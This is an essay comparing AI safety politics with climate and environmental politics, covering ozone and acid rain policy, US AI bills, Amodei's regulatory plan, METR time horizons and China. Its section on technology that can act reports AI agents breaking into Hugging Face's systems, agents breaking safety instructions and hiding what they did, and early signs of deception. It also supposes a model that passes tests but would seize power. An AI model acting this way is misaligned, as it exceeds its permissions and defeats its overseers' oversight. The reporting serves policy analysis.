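The treaty was also easy to strengthen. If members couldn't agree unanimously on faster cuts to a chemical already on the list, a two-thirds majority could impose them on everyone. By 1992 rich countries had agreed to end almost all CFC production by 1996. Every member of the UN eventually joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

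Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. The US Senate approved that agreement in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, when hardly any climate measure could win Republican votes. American chemical companies, which again had newer products to sell, supported it.

### The market in acid rain permits

Sulphur dioxide from coal plants causes acid rain. During the 1980s Congress could not agree on who should pay to cut these emissions, because the dirtiest plants were in the Midwest and much of the damage was in the Northeast and Canada. The Environmental Defense Fund then helped George H. W. Bush's White House design a market in emission permits, which Congress adopted in 1990.

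The law capped total emissions at roughly half their 1980 level and let power companies trade permits. Suppose two plants each have to cut 10,000 tons, at $100 a ton for the first and $500 a ton for the second. If each makes its own cuts, they spend $6 million in total. If the first plant cuts 20,000 tons and sells its spare permits to the second, the same reduction costs $2 million.

Companies received most of their permits free. Those that installed scrubbers got extra permits, which helped high-sulphur coal mines. Western mines with cleaner coal, and the railways that carried it, stood to gain even more. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia fell one vote short of winning special aid for his state's miners, who stood to lose. The final bill passed by 401 votes to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate.

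Emissions fell faster than the law required, at well under half the cost the government had forecast. Some of the savings came from earlier railway deregulation, which had made western coal cheaper to transport. After 2008, court rulings and new regulations forced particular states to cut emissions regardless of how many permits their companies held, and the permits became almost worthless. Emissions kept falling and are now more than 90% below their 1990 level.

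### The climate bill that failed

Climate campaigners tried to repeat this on a larger scale. In 2007 the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and two other nonprofits formed the US Climate Action Partnership with companies including General Electric, Duke Energy, BP America and DuPont. They agreed on a plan for a carbon market. Much of their plan went into the bill that the House passed in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. To win support, its sponsors agreed to give away about 85% of the early permits.

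The Senate never voted on the Waxman-Markey climate bill. Supporters needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats from coal and manufacturing states were reluctant. BP America, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the U.S. Climate Action Partnership in February 2010. Lindsey Graham, the main Republican negotiator, withdrew in April, and the Democratic leadership gave up in July.

In the best-known explanation of the climate bill's failure, published in 2013, the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that green groups had bargained with business leaders in Washington while Republican voters and activists turned against climate policy. By 2009 a Republican who compromised could expect a primary challenge, and deals with companies such as General Electric could not prevent that. Health reformers, who won their law in the same Congress, had built a network of organisations across the states,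 whereas the green groups had mostly bought advertising. Skocpol wanted a simpler plan in which the government would sell all the emissions permits and divide the money equally among residents.

Skocpol's argument about the Republicans is convincing, but her argument about the payments is less so. Canada introduced a carbon charge in 2019 and returned most of the money to households. Opponents still made it so unpopular that a Liberal government scrapped the consumer charge in 2025. Health reformers also had a president who made their bill his priority, so their network may not explain the difference.

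American emissions in 2020 were lower than the failed bill would have required. The pandemic reduced emissions, but so did shale gas and wind power, which had replaced many coal plants because they were cheaper.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

In 2022 Democrats stopped trying to limit emissions and instead paid companies and households to reduce them. The Inflation Reduction Act offered tax credits for wind, solar, nuclear power, batteries, electric cars and carbon capture. Official forecasters estimated its energy and climate spending at a little under $400 billion over ten years, but most of the credits had no upper limit, and some later estimates exceeded $1 trillion.

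Nearly every energy company could get something from the Inflation Reduction Act, including oil companies that wanted to bury carbon dioxide. Unions liked the larger tax credits for projects that paid standard wages. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, secured new oil and gas leases over the objections of many environmental justice groups. Because the law consisted mostly of taxes and spending, Democrats could use a procedure that avoids the filibuster. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with no Republican votes.

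Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act hoped that factories in Republican districts would protect it, and most of the new manufacturing investment did go there. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the law's energy credits. Nearly all of them then voted for the tax bill that cut the credits. The bill ended the credit for new electric cars in September 2025, and it required wind and solar projects to start construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for credits. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, batteries and carbon capture mostly survived.

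| Case | Who allied | What industry stood to gain | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientists, green groups, both parties and eventually DuPont | A market for substitutes and the same rules for foreign rivals | Nearly everything, and governments strengthened it |
| Acid rain market, 1990 | A Republican president, one green group and large majorities in Congress | Free permits, and sales for cleaner coal and railways | The cuts in pollution, but not the market |
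| Carbon market, 2009–10 | Green groups and large companies | Free permits and predictable rules | No federal law |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Democrats, unions, green groups and clean energy companies | Tax credits | Some credits, and whatever companies had already built |

An alliance with business was not enough by itself, since DuPont supported both the first treaty and the failed carbon bill. CFCs were a small part of the economy, but almost every business and household used fossil fuels. A climate law had far more potential losers, including companies whose main product it threatened.

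### Making clean energy cheap

Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus had predicted this kind of trouble in their 2004 essay *The Death of Environmentalism*. They argued that green groups treated global warming as a pollution problem to be solved by limiting emissions, and had nothing to offer people who worried about jobs. They wanted a public investment programme instead, and praised a proposal to spend $300 billion on clean energy over ten years. Two decades later, Nordhaus explained in *Environmentalism is Antithetical to Abundance* that earlier pollutants came from a fairly small set of uses, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost everything people do, so stopping it means building a new energy economy.

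According to this theory, campaigners should make the clean option cheap instead of making the dirty one expensive, so that voters lose nothing and companies switch voluntarily. The Inflation Reduction Act largely followed this approach, as Nordhaus and his allies often point out.

Solar power is its best evidence. According to Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when the essay appeared, around 2023. The price has tended to fall by roughly 20% each time the total number of panels ever made doubles:

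**price after *n* doublings = starting price × 0.8ⁿ**

Ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many panels, cut the price to roughly a tenth. But somebody has to buy the early panels while they are expensive. The American space programme bought some, and Japan subsidised rooftop systems in the 1990s. In 2000 Germany made grid companies buy solar power at a high fixed price for 20 years and pass the cost on to their customers. Chinese manufacturers then used cheap state-backed loans to build huge factories to meet the demand.

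The cost of solar panels fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed around 60% of the fall to policies that expanded the market, mostly because larger sales paid for private research and bigger factories. They attributed much of the rest to publicly funded research. So governments made solar power cheap, as the ecomodernists recommend, but partly by regulating. Germany's purchase rule raised the price of everyone's electricity, including power from coal.

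The Montreal Protocol also only partly fits the theory. DuPont's substitutes were not cheaper than CFCs, and the company stopped developing them when it expected no law. Governments acted before most of the replacements were on sale. Substitutes can therefore lead to regulation, but a credible threat of regulation can also lead companies to develop substitutes.

Degrowth advocates reply that cheap clean energy often adds to fossil fuels instead of replacing them, so they would limit fossil fuels directly. The sociologist Richard York studied most of the world's countries over about fifty years and found in 2012 that each extra unit of electricity from other sources displaced less than a tenth of a unit from fossil fuels. York's data end before solar power became cheap. Britain has since closed its last coal plant, but it also taxed carbon from power stations, so both sides can cite its success.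 World emissions were still rising in 2025.

The degrowth reply is stronger on energy than on politics. In 2023, France banned some short domestic flights, a policy close to what degrowth advocates want. A citizens' assembly had proposed banning flights wherever a train took less than four hours. After the airline industry objected, parliament reduced the threshold to two and a half hours, and the ban covered three routes.

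### Bootleggers and Baptists

Critics of alliances between campaigners and companies suspect that the companies write the rules to suit themselves. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. He had joined a federal office that reviewed regulations, expecting industry to welcome his efforts to remove costly ones, but found that some companies were afraid he would succeed.

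Yandle's example was the American laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol without competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers gave them money. Yandle's later essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, adds that bootleggers care most about the details, because they want to stop legal Sunday sales without stopping Sunday drinking.

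Yandle gives the 1977 Clean Air Act as an example. It required every new coal plant to install scrubbers, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. This pleased environmental groups. It also pleased producers of high-sulphur coal, because power companies no longer had much reason to buy low-sulphur coal. The 1990 permit market removed most of that advantage by letting companies choose how to cut emissions. Yandle treats rules that require a particular technology, or that are stricter for new plants than for old ones, as signs that bootleggers are at work.

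Yandle's theory is useful for identifying who gains from a rule, but it can't show that the rule is bad. DuPont was a bootlegger by his definition, yet the ozone layer is recovering. Almost any law benefits somebody, so a sceptic can nearly always find a bootlegger. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that such alliances "need not be cynical", since people in a company may sincerely support the cause.

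Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* applied the idea to AI after Sam Altman asked the Senate for regulation in May 2023. But OpenAI had privately lobbied the EU the year before to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would hardly have done that. OpenAI may have wanted rules in general, as long as no particular rule was expensive.

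### What AI bills gave up

Four AI bills have advanced far enough to test the theory. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut down their models. SB 53 replaced it with rules that mostly require companies to publish information. New York's RAISE Act ended up similar to SB 53. The EU's AI Act is much broader and also covers uses such as hiring and policing.

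| Law | Main supporters | Main opponents | What its sponsors gave up | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union, Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capitalists, some Democrats in Congress | A new agency, criminal penalties for false statements, and most lawsuits before any harm | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
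| SB 53 | Safety groups and Anthropic | Technology trade groups and some venture capitalists | Compulsory outside audits, along with SB 1047's shutdown rules and duty of care | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Safety groups and its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes | Trade groups and Andreessen's venture capital firm | A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and fines of up to $30 million, now $3 million | Law since December 2025, with most duties due to start in January 2027 |
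| EU AI Act | The European Parliament, consumer and civil rights groups | At different stages, AI companies and the French, German and Italian governments | Stricter rules for general-purpose models | Rules for frontier models in force; in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months |

SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted nearly every startup. The largest companies fought it, which is hard to explain if they wanted regulation to protect them from small competitors. Anthropic asked for several of the amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, which was much weaker support than DuPont gave the ozone treaty. Newsom objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, as well as smaller models, which might be just as dangerous.

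SB 53 fits Yandle's pattern more closely. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so the law required little change from it and made its rivals do the same. But any advantage to Anthropic was small, because most of the other leading labs had also promised to publish such plans, and the heavier duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue.

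Safety advocates won both state laws by removing nearly everything that would let a government stop a dangerous model. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the Montreal Protocol also started with a modest target. But its members could tighten the limits by a vote, whereas under SB 53 a state department recommends updates each year and the legislature can ignore them.

A reporting law also works only if companies know what they have to report. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal a month later. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the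 reason.

Congress has been slower. In July 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk disclosures and independent evaluation of frontier models. LawAI reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill preempting state AI laws, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that it doesn't write today's technical standards into law. Regulators could then update the rules, but they would also have more to decide, and companies can lobby regulators too.

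### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Amodei's November outline would require much more than SB 53. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the details. Labs would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not just before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and the government could stop a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, as bank supervisors do in large banks. A qualified agency would block models that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards. The plan also includes the 60-to-90-day waiting period for using new models in AI research.

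David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would control its own regulation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. Critics of the industry also distrust Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed in September that competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

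Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, and a startup with $100 million would spend 20%. But if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, as much of SB 53 does, the startup pays nothing. Parekh writes that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Sacks had a better case against the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. It used a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), and a fixed threshold catches more startups as computing gets cheaper.

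Exempting small companies creates the problem Newsom complained about. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. A law will either burden startups by covering these models or miss some of the danger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments disagree about such questions of scope, which have often held up legislation.

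Anthropic's public statements can't show whether it is acting in the public interest, because a selfish company would say the same things. The details of the law are better evidence, and several parts of the outline would hurt Anthropic. A waiting period most hurts the company with the best model, and a government that can stop training runs can stop Anthropic's. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. A company seeking protection would usually want the opposite on both points.

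Other parts would help Anthropic. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would slow some of Anthropic's competitors, although he also has security reasons for this. Limits on new models might also preserve the lead of companies that already have strong ones, much as the 1977 scrubber rule favored old coal plants by exempting them. A law could reduce that advantage by applying the same tests to models already in use.

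Anthropic's private actions matter more than the outline. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a federal law override state laws only on the safety functions it covered. The Decoder reported that Anthropic wanted this only if the federal rules were at least as strict. Mowshowitz and others thought the October draft fell short of that. If Anthropic lobbies for a bill that matches the November outline, and keeps supporting it when Congress makes it more expensive for the company, Sacks's charge will look weak. If Anthropic accepts broad preemption in exchange for light disclosure rules, he will have been largely right.

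The company's behaviour if it lost its lead would also be informative, since a waiting period would then mostly slow its rivals. Researchers could also compare how many new labs start up, and what compliance costs them, before and after laws such as SB 53. Share prices are weaker evidence. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors didn't expect the plan to destroy profits, but that may be because they thought Congress would never pass it.

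Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws. In September Sacks had told the labs to go ahead and slow down without anyone's permission, according to Saunders (*AIPolitics 29*, 2026), and the Republican Speaker of the House said that safety was the companies' responsibility. Terry described a "chilly reception" for the new proposals outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Londono thinks the threat of a presidential veto will push Democrats towards lighter rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

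A voluntary slowdown is a weak alternative to a law. Anthropic's wait lasts only 14 days, which BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes partly to pressure from investors. A lab that waited 90 days alone would give its competitors nearly three months to advance. A company might therefore sincerely want a law that binds both it and its competitors, just as American CFC producers preferred a treaty to rules that applied only to them.

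### What could be AI's cheap solar panel?

The AI equivalent of cheap solar power would be a safe system that customers preferred anyway. Some safety work already helps sell models, because businesses don't want a chatbot that insults customers or deletes their files. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices.

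These incentives work best for faults that customers and recruits can see. They do little about a model that behaves well in every test but would seize power if it could. Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI, and suggests that limits on nuclear weapons may be a better guide than clean energy.

Legal liability can make it cheaper for a company to prevent accidents than to risk them. Suppose a safeguard reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. If the company would have to pay for the accident, the safeguard saves it $80 million a year on average, so it should buy the safeguard if it costs less than that. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it isn't enough on its own.

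A substitute like DuPont's needs only to be affordable, because the law creates the demand. Bengio's "Scientist AI" could do some of the work of an AI agent without acting in the world. Labs would probably not switch to it voluntarily, but a government could more easily restrict autonomous agents if scientists and companies had an alternative. Someone would first have to show that Scientist AI worked and was good enough for most customers.

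Cheap, reliable testing may arrive sooner. Second Thoughts argues that technical advances make new policies possible. For example, a government can't require watermarks on AI-generated content until somebody invents one that is hard to remove. A law against training dangerous models likewise needs a test that detects them. Companies that sold such tests would want the law to require them, which would give safety advocates bootleggers of their own. But the testing companies would also be tempted to please the labs that hired them, so Anthropic's June framework proposes rating evaluators and assigning them to labs.

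The lab with the best safeguards would gain most from a law that required them. Today that might be Anthropic, so its self-interest is the reason to suspect its proposals and also why they might pass. DuPont was in the same position in 1986, but governments could measure how much CFC a factory made and scientists could measure the ozone layer, whereas nobody can yet measure whether Anthropic's safeguards would work on a superintelligent system.

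Governments could copy the treaty's trade penalties more easily. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so the countries that control the supply could refuse to sell to any country that rejected common safety rules. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, would be an unlikely ally because it would lose sales. But Parekh points out that a limit on what models can do, unlike a limit on computing power, would not directly reduce demand for chips. That would give Nvidia less reason to fight Amodei's plan, though it has opposed him all year over chip sales to China.

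## Where does the comparison break down?

Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and climate campaigners never had so small a target. AI also differs from climate change in its speed, evidence, benefits, ability to act and role in international rivalry. Some of these differences make it easier to build a coalition than it was for the climate movement.

### A few labs and billions of emitters

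A strict climate policy costs nearly every voter something. In 2018 a planned rise in French fuel taxes set off the yellow vest protests, which drew many people who had to drive to work. By contrast, *Notes from the other existential risk* counts a handful of frontier labs and a dozen or two states that matter for AI. A law on how those labs train models would not raise household heating bills. Second Thoughts predicts that AI safety measures will cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy system, though this leaves out whatever people lose by waiting for AI's benefits.

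Defenders of the analogy can reply that climate change has few culprits too. In 2014 the geographer Richard Heede traced 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to just 90 producers of coal, oil, gas and cement. Those companies were still hard to regulate because their customers wanted the fuel. Frontier labs could become as hard to restrain once hospitals, schools and armies depend on them.

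The number of developers may also grow. If the cost of matching today's best model fell by two thirds a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $12 million in four years. A safety coalition may therefore have to act soon to use an advantage that the climate movement lacked.

### How fast AI is improving

Scientists have measured atmospheric carbon dioxide on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa since 1958. The concentration has risen by about a third, and its graph, the Keeling Curve, became the best-known picture of climate change. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's graph of time horizons, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it shows an estimate, not a physical quantity.

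An AI model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate instead. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

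**log-odds of success = β × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length)**

The number β shows how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the time horizon, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes.

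A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It doesn't mean that the model can do any two-hour job, because the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and the people doing them know no more about the project than a new freelancer would.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time of their paper had a horizon of less than an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a new, harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon among public models at 27 hours. If that pace continued, horizons would grow about a hundredfold during a single two-year Congress.

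The trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's score. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

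A doubling of the time horizon is harder to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius for temperature.

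Progress also looks slower outside the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates in METR's units with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models at work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap may reflect vague or impossible assignments, which METR's tests leave out. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness at METR, where staff judged that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, although the newest models' attempts were borderline acceptable and those from a year earlier clearly were not.

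AI is changing much faster than the climate, even if its effects on real work lag far behind. Washington State's campaigners needed five years and three attempts to get a carbon price, and AI campaigners may not have time for two failed attempts. But the speed also helps them, because voters can see AI change between one election and the next, whereas climate campaigners asked voters to make sacrifices partly for their grandchildren.

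Second Thoughts argues that the climate movement's patience is still the right model. It cites the Inflation Reduction Act, whose details were fairly new but came from organisations that had spent years, often decades, building expertise and contacts. On this view, campaigners should build such organisations before they know exactly which laws to ask for. That is good advice if the most serious AI risks will come only in the medium or long run, but less useful if they are a year or two away. Second Thoughts expected the longer timeline in about 2023, when the best model, GPT-4, had a time horizon of about four minutes.

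### Evidence and expert consensus

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives campaigners and politicians a common account of the science. Scientists write its reports, and then governments approve the summaries line by line. This is slow, but governments find it awkward to deny a sentence they have approved. In 1995 the panel saw a "discernible" human influence on the climate, and by 2021 it called human-caused warming unequivocal.

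AI has younger and looser equivalents. Countries at a 2023 summit in Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers, but the experts had the final say over the text. This let them work quickly and write frankly, but no government has to stand by what they wrote. The UN set up a separate panel of 40 experts in 2025. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned in its first report that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI is clear.

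Experts disagree on the most important number, the likelihood of losing control of AI, and nobody can check their estimates with an instrument. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that their views vary widely. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* collects estimates of 20% from Jonas Vollmer, 40% from Buck Shlegeris and over 90% from Max Tegmark. These figures aren't directly comparable, since Vollmer's is for AI killing people and running the world, while Tegmark's is for losing control if there is no regulation.

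An AI safety coalition is harder to keep together than a climate coalition because members who disagree about the danger can't settle the matter by measuring something, so each group trusts its own experts. Campaigners also have little progress to show their supporters. A climate group can point to a new wind farm, but an AI safety group may only be able to point to another year without a disaster.

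Climate science was less settled than this contrast suggests. In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range in 2013. Governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992, before the Intergovernmental Panel said it could detect human influence. The American parties also split over climate despite the scientific consensus, and *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that campaigners relied too heavily on the message that 97% of scientists agree.

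AI campaigners' weaker consensus may therefore hurt them less at home than one would expect. It could hurt them more abroad, because rival governments need to agree on what the danger is before they can agree on what a treaty should limit. The evidence is improving, though. Yoshua Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 (*Yoshua Bengio*) that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year, when researchers saw early signs of deception in frontier models.

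### What people would have to give up

*Notes from the other existential risk* says nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer, so it is much harder to argue for restraint with AI. AI already produces results that scientists want, such as new algorithms and predicted protein structures, and it could next produce treatments for diseases that voters have.

Patients could then become powerful opponents of a slowdown. In 1988 AIDS activists blockaded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration because it was taking too long to approve drugs, and the agency soon gave patients faster access to experimental treatments. Those activists were mostly on the left and distrusted drug companies. Similar groups today might agree with the AI ethics camp about corporate power and with accelerationists about speed.

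Fossil fuels have saved lives by heating homes and making fertiliser, and in 2014 the coal company Peabody ran a campaign presenting coal as a cure for energy poverty. Voters tend to resist losing something they already have more than they resist waiting for something new. A fuel tax makes a car that someone drives every day more expensive to run, whereas a pause in AI training delays a medicine that may never exist. This favours campaigners for a pause for now, but their advantage shrinks with each treatment that AI helps to discover.

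People may be able to keep some of AI's benefits without the danger by choosing AI tools over agents, whereas a driver in 1990 could not buy petrol that released no carbon dioxide.

### A technology that can act

Unlike carbon dioxide, an AI agent can look for gaps in its safeguards. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, attributes the breach partly to poor cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

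AI can also speed up its own development. METR recently studied this at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thought AI's own research probably explained most of the increase. However, outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

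Warming speeds itself up too, for example when thawing soil releases methane. Climate campaigners have also always faced opponents that could plan, persuade and do research, namely oil companies. Exxon's own scientists accurately forecast global warming from the late 1970s, but the company later spent years publicly casting doubt on the science.

Some of the AI ethics camp would say that in AI too, companies are the only agents that matter. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue that talk of a "runaway model" shifts blame from a product's maker to the product. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, similarly objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. BP's advertising in the 2000s had a comparable effect when it popularised the "carbon footprint", which drew attention to customers instead of oil companies.

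These critics are right that OpenAI is responsible for the Hugging Face breach and should pay for the damage, whether or not its agents had goals of their own. But the distinction still matters for preventing another breach, because a company can sincerely try to control a system and fail.

Oil executives never feared that their product would act against them, but lab executives say they fear something like that from AI. This gives campaigners and labs a common interest in keeping control of AI, and so a basis for alliance, on top of the hopes for the future that many of them already share.

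On the other hand, people can become attached to an AI model and defend it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Some of those users were grieving for a companion. If a government ordered a model shut down, people who were fond of the model could protest.

### What the climate movement got wrong about China

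For years many climate campaigners saw China as an obstacle because it refused binding targets and helped cause the collapse of the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. It is still by far the largest emitter, and analysts rate its net-zero plans as highly insufficient.

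The writer sees a similar mistake in the way Americans talk about AI. Frontier labs can use a race with China as an excuse to avoid regulation at home, while China takes part in international talks and has shown concern for safety in its revised governance framework. Climate diplomacy gives some reason to try negotiating. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate goals together in 2014, which helped make the Paris Agreement possible a year later.

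The history of solar power is weaker support, because China built its factories to gain exports, cleaner air and less dependence on imported fuel, not to help the climate. Campaigners had misjudged China's interests more than its goodwill. For AI, the equivalent question is whether China's government would gain from restraint. A ruling party that worries about losing control of its population has reason to worry about losing control of AI, but it also wants the military and economic power AI could bring.

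Rivalry is more dangerous in AI because a country that falls behind could become militarily weaker. But a country that slows down also does more to protect itself than a country that cuts emissions. Suppose that AI labs in the United States and China each have an independent 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The total risk is:

**1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%**

If one country stops, it lowers the risk to 5%, removing almost half of the danger on its own. By contrast, if the United States ended all of its carbon emissions, the world's would fall by only about an eighth. The calculation assumes that the other country doesn't speed up or misuse its lead, but opponents of a pause expect that it would.

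In American politics, fear of China can bring conservatives who want to restrict chip exports and keep labs secure into a safety coalition, but many of them would oppose a treaty with China. A safety campaign that relies on their support may find it difficult to ask for a treaty later.

### Reasoning from one movement

Each of these six differences could change which alliances work. If each is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and climate change is only one of them, so its history can't show which feature caused its failures. Writers who compare AI with climate change also chose it knowing how it had turned out. Someone who wanted to warn against partisanship could pick American climate politics, and someone who wanted to recommend activism could pick the fall in emissions forecasts.

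One reply is that environmentalism contains many cases with different outcomes, including the ozone treaty, acid rain, nuclear power, GM crops and climate politics in different countries. These cases help, but they are not independent tests, because many of the same organisations and governments took part in all of them. Most of the evidence on partisanship is also about one country.

Nuclear weapons are closer to AI than environmental politics is in the number of actors and the importance of rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms treaties while they were enemies. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve one that eliminated a whole class of missiles, under a Republican president whom peace protesters had opposed in large numbers. Someone who had studied only this case would expect Republicans and Democrats to accept an AI treaty if inspectors could verify it,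 and would expect the strongest countries to keep the technology, as nine countries have kept nuclear weapons.

Tobacco is closer to AI in that a few rich companies lobbied against regulation. Campaigners mostly treated those companies as enemies. States and cities acted before Congress did, and lawsuits forced the companies to publish internal documents and, in 1998, to promise 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. American adults' smoking rate fell from 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022. If AI followed the same course, courts and state laws would matter more than alliances with labs. But campaigners against smoking had evidence from decades of mass deaths, and nobody wants to wait for that kind of evidence with AI.

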